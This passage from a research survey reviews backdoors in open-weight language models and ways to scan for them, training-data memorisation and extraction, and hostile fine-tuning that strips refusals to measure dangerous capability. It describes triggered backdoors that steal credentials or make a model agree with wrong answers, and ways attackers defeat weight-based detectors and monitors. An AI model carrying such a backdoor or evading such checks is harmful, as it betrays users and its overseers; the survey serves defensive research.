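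Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports some success with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its input during training. Backdoors are difficult to edit out of a model because the part that recognises a trigger may not be the part that acts on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to French or German after a trigger. Some features of their internal activity detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

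### Scanning a model before use

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It relies on three regularities. First, backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so with the right prompting they output fragments that may include the trigger. Second, when a trigger appears, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes much more predictable. Third, an approximate trigger often works nearly as well as the exact one.

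Approximate triggers make the search far smaller than 10¹⁵. In some models, one token of the original trigger was enough to activate the backdoor, and there are only 100,000 single tokens to try. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could set off the harmful behaviour.

The scanner collects text that the model recites, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, according to Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), and raised no alarm on 13 clean models, according to Matsuoka.

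The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft says that varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code, are harder to handle. Many dangerous backdoors would probably produce varied outputs. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports a test of this on a backdoor trained for the study, in which only 1 of 512 samples of recited text was related to the backdoor. An attacker who edits weights directly, as Tanveer did, may leave no poisoned documents for the model to recite.

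Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorisation. They fine-tune a trusted model until its internal activity matches the suspect model's on ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then compare the two models on a wider set of prompts and look for large differences. In one test, obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered the backdoor, and prompts close to that subject also stood out, which would give an auditor a clue to the trigger.

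The researchers scored each test by how near the top of the list the relevant prompts appeared, with 1 being a perfect ranking. The Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A reconstruction of one of the *Sleeper Agents* models scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, so the list would have helped an auditor much less. The researchers also added some prompts close to the triggers by hand, because they assumed any large collection would contain them. That is plausible for Harry Potter, but an attacker could choose a more obscure subject.

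Activation probes are simple programs that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether it is about to misbehave. Matsuoka reports that probes separated triggered from ordinary behaviour in sleeper agents with an AUROC above 99%, which means a probe would almost always score a triggered example higher than an ordinary one. But a probe reacts only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for showing that a model is safe before installation.

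Most of these methods require the weights, so a customer of a hosted model can't run Microsoft's scanner or Haselhorst's comparison and has to rely on the host to do it. Publishing the weights therefore helps defenders against backdoors, although for refusals it mostly helps attackers.

### Reading a trigger without running the model

Khilar, an independent researcher, found that a trigger can leave a detectable mark in a model's weights. The method compares a suspect model with the trusted model it was fine-tuned from and measures how strongly the changes affect each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar also measures a few clean fine-tuned models and looks for a token that stands out only in the suspect. In one example, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested, and the method ranked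 "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two very small models. Khilar then tried to defeat it. In one set of tests, the attacker avoided changing the parts of the model that the method reads and disguised them with other changes. The method failed on all 16 of these models, and the backdoor still worked perfectly in the eight where the disguise was random noise. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it, without weakening the backdoor, by training the model to keep the method's suspicion score low. But the trigger remained the top candidate in some part of every model trained this way, so a better way of combining the evidence might recover it.

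Khilar's method needs a trusted copy of the original model, so it is useful against someone who alters and reuploads a model, but not against the original developer or poisoned pre-training data, since the original would contain the same backdoor. Khilar also doesn't claim that the results extend to models much above a billion weights, and cites an earlier weight-based detector that was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but scored 0.65 on models with seven billion, where guessing would score 0.5.

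Finding a mark in the weights doesn't remove the backdoor either. When Khilar restored the original value of every weight the method had examined, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

Scanners may be unable to find some backdoors. Khilar cites proofs that someone who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient test, though these proofs cover simpler kinds of network than today's language models. Khilar also cites an argument that an attacker who can only poison training examples is in a weaker position, because an auditor can reconstruct from the weights anything the model can learn from examples. If both are right, a backdoor built in by a dishonest developer would be harder to detect than one planted through text on websites.

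### False alarms

Suppose a site that hosts models scans 10,000 of them, 10 of which contain backdoors. A scanner that finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would raise about 109 alarms, of which 100 would be false. The table shows how the result depends on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,998 | 0.4% |
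| 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% |

Microsoft's test on 13 clean models was far too small to show which row applies. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, the testers would need to scan roughly 300 clean models without a false alarm.

Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". A hosting site that investigated every suspicious model would therefore have to investigate every clean one too. If it ignored that label, it would have missed one of the five backdoored models, though the sample is very small.

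False alarms take less work to check when a scanner identifies a possible trigger, because an analyst can type it in and see what happens. They could probably work through 109 such alarms in a few days. If the scanner reports only a suspicion score, the analyst still has to search for the trigger. If a suspected trigger has no effect, the model could still have a backdoor, because the scanner might have identified the wrong part of the trigger.

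### Watching what an agent does

A backdoor must take some action to steal credentials, so a firm can look for that action instead of the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each command before the agent runs it. A small program flags potentially dangerous commands, and a language model checks the conversation to determine whether the user's request justified them. The monitor caught all the malicious commands and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. It needs no access to the weights, so it would also work with a hosted model.

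All the malicious commands contained the same upload, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor caught one kind of theft. The false-alarm rate is more informative, because the legitimate commands were varied. At that rate, an agent running 1,000 legitimate commands a day would trigger about 17 false alarms, which someone would have to check. The monitor also wouldn't help if the backdoor worked through the task itself, for instance by writing insecure code when the user asked for code.

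Pallakonda and colleagues also sampled from the models at high temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. At the highest setting, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in 2% to 4% of responses without the trigger, while a clean model never did. Anyone with the weights can run this test with little compute, but the researchers searched for a command they already knew. A firm that didn't know the command would need some other way to recognise it as suspicious.

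Their last successful method compared how far fine-tuning had moved the weights. The poisoned models' weights had moved about 2.2 times as far as a clean model's at the smaller size and about 1.5 times as far at the larger. The method requires training a clean model the same way for comparison, which a hosting site might be able to do but most users couldn't. It may also fail if the uploader lies about the model's training.

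Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage from a backdoor, as it does with prompt injection. As Matsuoka points out, a model on an isolated computer can't send anything to an attacker, whatever its weights contain.

### Evidence from released models

No public report seems to show that a major open-weight release carried a malicious backdoor. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 on a more specific scenario, in which a dormant instruction spreads through many agents and later makes them cause widespread damage. Matsuoka found experiments and incidents that showed individual parts of this sequence, but no documented case of the whole.

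At least one released model contains a deliberate backdoor, but it is harmless. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a nine-token Latin trigger during pre-training. The trigger makes the model switch from English to French.

DeepSeek-R1 is a more ambiguous case. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet. This resembles a backdoor, but the sensitive subjects only made flaws more frequent, whereas a backdoor like SilentCall's works almost every time. Training the model to follow the government's line on these subjects could have made its code worse as a side effect. CrowdStrike's finding is a good reason to check code the model writes carefully, but it doesn't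 show that anyone planted the behaviour.

The lack of confirmed backdoors in released models is weak evidence that those models are clean. A well-made backdoor does nothing until the attacker uses it, and the attacker might use it on only one victim. Researchers have mostly tested scanners on small models with backdoors they planted, so the scanners would probably miss some backdoors in the largest released models even if hosting sites used them routinely.

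### Copies altered by strangers

Thousands of refusal-free models are available online, and people who download them run weights that a stranger has edited. Whoever removed the refusals could have added a backdoor at the same time. The user would have no clean refusal-free version to compare the model with, because the original still has refusals and removing them changes the weights. Copies compressed to run on ordinary computers carry the same risk. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that whoever produces these copies can alter them as freely as the original publisher, and that a backdoor added at this point would reach the most users.

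This gives refusal bypasses a small advantage that the argument for discounting them leaves out. Someone who tricks the developer's original model into answering doesn't have to trust a stranger's altered copy. For small models the advantage mostly disappears, because a cautious user can check the original's hash and remove its refusals himself with a tool like Heretic. Altering a model the size of GLM-5.3 costs thousands of dollars, so most people would have to trust someone else's copy. Customers who rent an altered model from a company can't scan its weights.

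### What would settle it

A good test of scanners would include several hundred clean models and an undisclosed number of backdoored ones. The organisers would plant backdoors through poisoned pre-training data, fine-tuning and direct edits, and let the attackers study the scanners beforehand. Some clean models should have their refusals removed or their files compressed, since scanners will encounter many such models in practice. The models would need to be much larger than those in Khilar's study.

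To assess the threat from poisoned websites, researchers still need to plant a few hundred documents in a model's pre-training data, give the model the full safety training that a commercial developer would use, and check whether the trigger still works. The trigger should cause behaviour an attacker would want, such as leaking a file. If the backdoor usually disappeared, outsiders would be a minor threat to major releases, and the main concerns would be dishonest developers and altered copies.

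A single discovery could show that a popular model already has a malicious backdoor. Anyone with a copy of the model could type the trigger to confirm it, and comparing the copy's hash with a trusted one would show whether the backdoor was in the developer's own release. If it was, it might still be impossible to tell whether the developer planted it or picked it up in training data from a poisoned website.

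## Training data that can be recovered from the weights

A model can retain ordinary training text as well as text planted by an attacker. Training adjusts the weights to make the next token of each training text more probable. Most texts teach the model only general patterns, but it learns to continue some word for word, especially those that appear many times. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) distinguish memorisation from extraction in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. A model has memorised a passage if someone can reconstruct it from the model by any means, and extraction is the case in which the model outputs it. Extracting a long, distinctive passage proves that the model had memorised it, because the text can't have come from anywhere else, whereas failing to extract it is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorised it.

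### Measuring memorisation

Researchers usually give a model the opening of a training text and check whether it continues with the exact words. A single attempt can mislead, because models normally choose each token partly at random and may continue the same opening in different ways. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculate how probable the exact continuation is. At every step a model gives each possible next token a probability, so the probability of a continuation of n tokens is

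P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ is the probability of the correct first token, p₂ that of the correct second token once the first is in place, and so on.

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token continuation a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, because every token must be correct. Someone using a hosted service would need about 194 attempts on average to see it once. For 100 tokens, the probability drops to 0.0027%, or one success in about 37,600 attempts.

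Someone who holds the weights can calculate the probability that the model will produce a passage without generating any text, by running the passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This requires already having the passage, so it is more useful to a novelist checking whether a model has memorised her book than to a thief looking for text he has never seen. The thief gains more from unlimited private attempts and from searching for the most probable continuation instead of sampling each token at random. Cooper and colleagues say that this kind of search can often recover a passage in one attempt even when its probability is only about 0.1%.

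They count a 50-token continuation as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. To check that a model couldn't reach this level by luck, they ran the same test on novels published in 2025, after Meta had trained the models. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold. In one of the novels, every other passage had a probability less than a trillionth of the threshold.

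### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and some other developers used for training. They picked half of the books at random. The other half included very popular books, obscure ones and books by authors who had sued Meta. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, and at each step they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability of the next 50.

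Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984* almost completely. The table shows how much of the Harry Potter book lies in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

| Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
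| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

For more than two-fifths of the book, a prompt of 50 tokens would make the model produce the next 50 exactly at least half the time. In the same test on *Sandman Slim*, by one of the authors suing Meta, that share was at most 0.4% for every model.

An average extraction rate hides how unevenly a model memorises different books. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, so a company could truthfully call memorisation rare in that model even though it contains the whole of *1984*.

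Llama 3.1 70B's size partly explains how much it memorised, since larger models generally memorise more. But the test recovered only 3.9% of *The Alchemist* from DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% from Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about as large, compared with 49.1% from Llama. Newer Llama models also memorised more than older ones of similar size, although Meta used Books3 for all of them. Something in how Meta trained the newer models probably made the difference, perhaps how often it repeated the same text, but the study's results aren't enough to identify the cause.

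Low recovery rates may also understate what a model has memorised. The test recovered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. Recovery of other books levelled off well below that, so longer openings don't recover everything.

In the most extreme case, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening characters of the Harry Potter book, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from its own output. With a small adjustment at the chapter breaks, it produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page novel, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. They stress that the results for most of the books they tested were very different.

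### What chat training hides

These tests used base models, which continue whatever text they receive. Most people use chat versions, which are trained further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and which rarely recite long passages. That further training could have erased the memorised text or only made it harder to extract.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 405B. They gave each model a detailed summary of a passage and asked 100 times for the passage in the author's style. They scored each model by the share of a book's words that appear in at least one matching run of five or more words. The base model scored up to 92%, and the chat version scored 10.5% to 24.5%. After they fine-tuned the chat version on Haruki Murakami's novels, it scored 49.7% to 80.3%.

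Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 on Murakami, then tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. The average score was 48.5%, and the longest verbatim passages in the study exceeded 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% across all the books in the study and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's in a smaller test, while machine-written stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues think Woolf's novels were probably in the models' original training data, so training on them again made other text from that data easier to recall.

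Murakami's novels don't contain other authors' books, so the long passages the model recited from those books must already have been in its weights. The later training had changed what the model did with the text without deleting it, as with knowledge of toxic chemistry.

A separate study, *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It tested Llama 3.1 70B on out-of-copyright books, and the chat version recalled almost nothing. Fine-tuning that version on one workstation graphics card, with up to 1,000 excerpts from books outside the test, raised its output's similarity to the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to around 90%, close to the base model's. Similarity stayed near zero for two books that the free library Project Gutenberg added after Meta's cutoff for training data. If the fine-tuning had only made the model better at imitating old-fashioned prose,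 similarity should have risen for those books too.

Ma and colleagues compared just 30 tokens at a time and accepted approximate matches, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the Books3 study. They found that books with more ratings on Goodreads were easier to recover, probably because more copies and quotations of them exist online.

Someone who holds the weights may not need to fine-tune the model. Meta published the base versions of these Llama models alongside the chat versions, so anyone can download a version that was not trained to withhold memorized text.

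### The dispute over the coverage figure

Liu and colleagues say in their summary that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), who led the Books3 study, rejects this and calls the measure invalid in a September commentary, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.

Researchers normally require a match of about 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, to call it memorisation. A five-word match like "two cups on the table" could easily be a coincidence. The summaries also came from the real books and listed characters and events in order, so a good model could sometimes rebuild a short phrase from the prompt alone. Cooper wanted the same test run on books published after the models were trained, where any score would be a false alarm. Cooper sees a warning sign in GPT-4o's score of 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning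 on the machine-written stories, even though its longest exact match was only 18 words.

The study now includes two checks that Cooper found missing. In the first, Liu and colleagues scored the models' answers about one book against an unrelated book, and the average was 11.1%. That is far below 48.5%, but the prompts described the wrong book, so this check can't measure how much text leaked from the summaries. In the second, the unaltered GPT-4o received the same kind of summaries and averaged only 7.4%, which suggests that leakage alone doesn't explain the high scores. Cooper would reply that fine-tuning on real novels may make a model better at turning a summary into book-like prose.

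The second check breaks the scores down by the length of the matching runs. In the tests on other authors' books, runs of five to nine words accounted for 76.6% of the matched words, and runs of 50 or more for 5.6%. Multiplying that 5.6% by the average score of 48.5% gives about 2.7% of a typical book covered by runs of 50 or more words. This figure is much smaller than the average score but much harder to dispute. Some books are far above it. In GPT-4o's answers, these long runs covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

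Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text. The two sides disagree about how much text comes out and what it means for authors. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o answers cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. For that price, a pirate would get scattered fragments and would need the book itself to put them in order.

### A code model that recalled less after fine-tuning

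Fine-tuning can also make training data harder to extract. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) tested StarCoder2, a family of open-weight models for writing software, on 1,000 fragments of Java code that appeared more than three times in the training data. They gave the model 100 tokens of each fragment and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly.

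The smallest model reproduced 124 of 164 "data carriers" (dictionaries and similar lists of values), or 75.61%. After fine-tuning on 20,000 other Java files, it reproduced 31 of the 164, or 18.90%. Its recall of software licences dropped even more, from 68.55% to 6.45%.

These figures don't show that the data had left the weights, because the test checked only the model's most probable continuation. A fragment counted as lost if fine-tuning made a different token slightly more probable at just one of its 50 positions, even if the original token was still the second most probable. Comparing each fragment's probability before and after fine-tuning would have shown how much remained.

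The effect of fine-tuning probably also depends on its purpose. Salerno and colleagues trained StarCoder2 to complete unfamiliar code, whereas Ma and colleagues trained Llama to recall books from their openings. An attacker would choose the kind of training that helps him. He could also download the original StarCoder2 instead of the fine-tuned one, so the reduction in recoverable data helps only if a company publishes the fine-tuned model and keeps the original private.

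Fine-tuning also adds data that someone could extract. After three passes through the fine-tuning files, the smallest StarCoder2 model reproduced 63.1% of the fragments that appeared more than three times, up from 26.3% before fine-tuning, but fewer than 5% of the fragments that appeared once. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on patients' letters and then published the weights, details repeated across many letters would be most at risk.

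### Finding out whether a text was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker only tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a clinic fine-tuned a model on its HIV patients' records, an insurer who learned that a man's record was among them would learn his diagnosis without reading the record.

Having a model's weights helps an attacker surprisingly little in recovering its training data. Zingg and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, say that membership inference is only slightly stronger on open-weight models than on closed ones. It is generally weak on large general-purpose models and stronger on fine-tuned ones, so a clinic that fine-tuned a model would have more to worry about than the original model's developer.

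A weight holder can calculate the exact probability of any text, but a high probability is a clear sign of training data only when the model has memorised the text. The Books3 study suggests that only a small minority of text is memorised. A passage that the model was trained on once and didn't memorise probably gets much the same probability as one it was never trained on. The weights therefore help someone recover memorised text, but they reveal little about whether other text was in the training data.

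### Copyright holders and private people

Publishers and authors have the better evidence that models have memorised their work, but they probably lose fewer sales from it than the evidence suggests. Cooper and colleagues think people are unlikely to use language models to pirate books, because there are easier ways. The greater danger is legal liability for the developer. If a court decided that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the Harry Potter book, every download could count as distributing that copy, and the model had 105,029 downloads from Hugging Face in May 2025 alone. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open-weight models more harshly than hosted ones, but think it may, because a hosted model never leaves its owner's servers.

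A host can also block recitation of training data as it happens. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Gemini often returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it had been about to quote.

The harm to private people is more serious, but the evidence for it is thinner. Salerno and colleagues found numerous names, email addresses and GitHub links in the text that StarCoder2 had memorised, but they don't say how many. They also cite research in which a fine-tuned GPT-3 leaked personal information from its original training data. Ma and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could retrieve phone numbers and email addresses from a language model's answers. These findings show that personal details can be recovered, but not how many people's details someone could recover from a current open-weight model.

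Models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data. A phone number that appeared on one obscure page is much less likely to be memorized than a famous novel. But people whose details appear on many pages are more exposed, such as programmers whose names and email addresses are at the top of widely copied files.

Personal details are also much shorter than the passages in the book studies. A model could produce five common words by chance, but the chance of guessing a particular ten-digit phone number is one in ten billion. If a model gave a woman's correct number even 1% of the time, it would almost certainly have memorised it. An attacker would still have to tell her number from the wrong ones in the other 99% of answers, since models produce plausible numbers for anyone. With the weights, the attacker could compare the probabilities of different answers, but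 the most probable number might not be hers.

Memorised personal data matters in an open-weight model because a woman whose number the model has memorised would be safer if the developer had removed it. How much safer depends on where else the number appears. The model adds almost nothing if the number is still on her own website, but if she has deleted it everywhere else, the model may be the only place left to find it. A company hosting the model could block the number as soon as she complained, but nobody could do that for downloaded copies.

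Copyrighted books also pass the test, but the harm is much smaller because pirated copies are easy to find and a court can order compensation. In both cases the developer has to remove duplicate texts and personal details before training. This won't catch everything. Zingg and colleagues also cite evidence that models can infer sensitive facts about people from text that looks harmless, which removing details such as phone numbers would not prevent.

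### How many people are exposed

Researchers could get a first estimate of how much personal information models memorise by testing models whose training data is public, such as StarCoder2. They could collect the phone numbers, addresses and emails in that data, then compare how probable the model makes each one after the text that preceded it with how probable it makes invented details in the same format. This would give the share of real details that the model had memorised, without anyone having to publish them. The tests should cover large and small models, and chat versions after further fine-tuning, because a chat version as released could look much safer than it is.

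That estimate would exaggerate the danger, because a stalker usually has a name rather than the exact text before the phone number. A second test should therefore give people only the names of consenting volunteers and compare how many correct numbers they can find with the weights and with a search engine. If the weights added almost nothing, memorised personal data would be a minor problem in these models, however many details they contained. If the weights revealed even a few numbers that no longer appeared online, developers should search for such details before every release, and it would make sense for their bug bounties to reward people who find them.

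Liu and colleagues could settle the dispute about books with the control that Cooper asked for, which is to run their whole test on novels published after the models were trained. If those novels scored around 10%, most of the 48.5% average would be real memorisation, even though much of it comes in short pieces. If they scored around 40%, the average would mostly measure how well a model can rewrite a detailed summary, and only the long runs would count as evidence of memorisation.

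## Dangerous abilities beneath the refusals

A weight holder can get more from a model than the released version shows by removing its refusals, fine-tuning it and connecting it to tools. Refusal training can hide what the model already knows, much as chat training can hide a memorised novel. Gpt-oss's near-zero biology score is an example. Fine-tuning on specialist material can teach the model skills it lacked, and tools such as a web browser or a terminal let it look up facts and run programs. A developer can make refusals harder to remove or keep dangerous material out of the training data, but nothing in the weights can stop a weight holder from connecting a browser.

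OpenAI measured all three before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues introduced a method they called malicious fine-tuning, which trains a model to be as capable of harm as possible in order to estimate the worst case. They found little earlier work on open-weight releases to guide them.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could train the finished one much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's internal methods to train gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a task. They published only a general description of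 the training and kept the altered models private.

Removing the refusals took one round of this training. For biology, the researchers then rewarded the model for solving specialist problems while searching the web. In early experiments, the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they added protocols to the training in which OpenAI's o3 had inserted errors.

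They compared the result with a version of o3 without refusals and with other open-weight models.

| Test | What the model has to do | Human baseline | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80%, from the experts' most common answers | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
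| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | 54%, the 80th percentile of experts | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | Within the margin of error |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose faults in protocols that aren't available online | The 80th percentile of 12 experts | Worse | Clearly better |

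The altered model still fell short of the human experts at debugging protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on these tests and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered gpt-oss hadn't reached High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

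Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser. Abliteration is cheap and a browser is free, so an attacker with far less than a million dollars could probably get much of that improvement.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a program or decode something to find a hidden piece of text. On a harder, professional set kept for the final test, the altered model improved only slightly, within the margin of error. No model, including o3, solved any of five simulated computer networks that required a sequence of steps to attack without hints.

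gpt-oss didn't refuse these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and giving it a browser didn't help either. It ignored the browser 74% of the time, and its searches helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon, and specialist training did little to correct these general weaknesses. It would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching software on their own machine, but doing so on a live system would probably draw attention.

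Some of the study's limits make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and the researchers didn't try putting back the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. But they also didn't fine-tune the competing open models, which could have done better with fine-tuning, so gpt-oss probably added less to what attackers already had than the comparison suggests. The cybersecurity result isn't a good guide to the open models of 2026, which are much more capable.

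### What METR could and couldn't check

METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 and called six urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR counted eight as implemented and classed one of the urgent ones as partly addressed. The review led to at least one useful check, in which OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version of ProtocolQA because an earlier version had overestimated the models' performance.

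METR had also asked what would make a model count as High. OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see that the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from those thresholds.

OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI's scenario assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the weights for others to build on. The start-up intends no harm, but the next user would start from a more capable model than the one OpenAI tested.

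METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request, but says it didn't change its conclusions.

### Tests of open models released in 2026

Thinking Machines, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*). Inkling has 975 billion weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own safety tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study that the company credits partly to OpenAI's example.

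For that study, Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tasks. The company found no help for attackers beyond what existing open models offered. One of the outside organisations, FAR.AI, also tried to draw out dangerous abilities in these areas.

The study seems narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply, but not to get better at biology or hacking, so the result mainly concerns what the models could already do when they stopped refusing. It also gives conclusions without scores, which makes them hard to check. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card, the developer's description of the model and its tests, much shorter than he expected from an American AI company.

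Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, call tests under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Their account of how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 mentions safety evaluations but no such test. Anthropic tested some of the same things with an abliterated GLM-5.3, but its researchers only removed refusals and did so after the release.

Governments have mostly tested models as released. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it used the settings DeepSeek recommends and didn't describe any fine-tuning. Such evaluations help compare models, but a released model's score is only a lower limit on what someone with the weights could get from it.

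### The safety gap in larger models

A model's safety gap is the difference between what it does with its safeguards and what it can do without them. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, describes software for measuring it. FAR.AI tested five chat models from Meta's Llama 3 family, ranging from one billion to 405 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. It then removed the refusals, either by fine-tuning or by suppressing the internal activity associated with refusal, and measured how often the models answered dangerous questions.

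Larger models answered more of the chemistry questions correctly, and they complied far more often once FAR.AI had removed their safeguards. FAR.AI multiplies the two rates:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Suppose a small model answers 40% of the questions correctly and a large one 80%, and both comply with 10% of dangerous requests as released and 90% after alteration. If the score is accuracy multiplied by compliance, alteration raises the small model's score from 0.04 to 0.36 and the large one's from 0.08 to 0.72. The gap between the released and altered scores is therefore 0.32 for the small model and 0.64 for the large one, although their refusals are equally weak. This gap also widened with model size in FAR.AI's tests.

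A developer who only tracks refusal rates would miss this. Two generations of a model could refuse equally often and lose their refusals equally fast, but an attacker with the weights would get more from the second. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to estimate the gap before training, when they can still change the model's size.

The formula gives only a rough measure. A model that knows no chemistry would still score above zero if it always complied, because it would guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. FAR.AI also used different kinds of question to measure accuracy and compliance. A model could choose the right option from a list and still give poor advice when asked to explain a procedure. FAR.AI says that its small datasets may not fully reveal what a model can do, and it had tested its fine-tuning software only on models of up to 70 billion weights. The measurements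 cover abilities that refusals hide, but not those a model might gain from the specialist training or tools that OpenAI added.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If the size of the safety gap depends partly on what a model knows, a developer could try to keep it from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on all of the text, and for the others they first removed documents related to biological threats.

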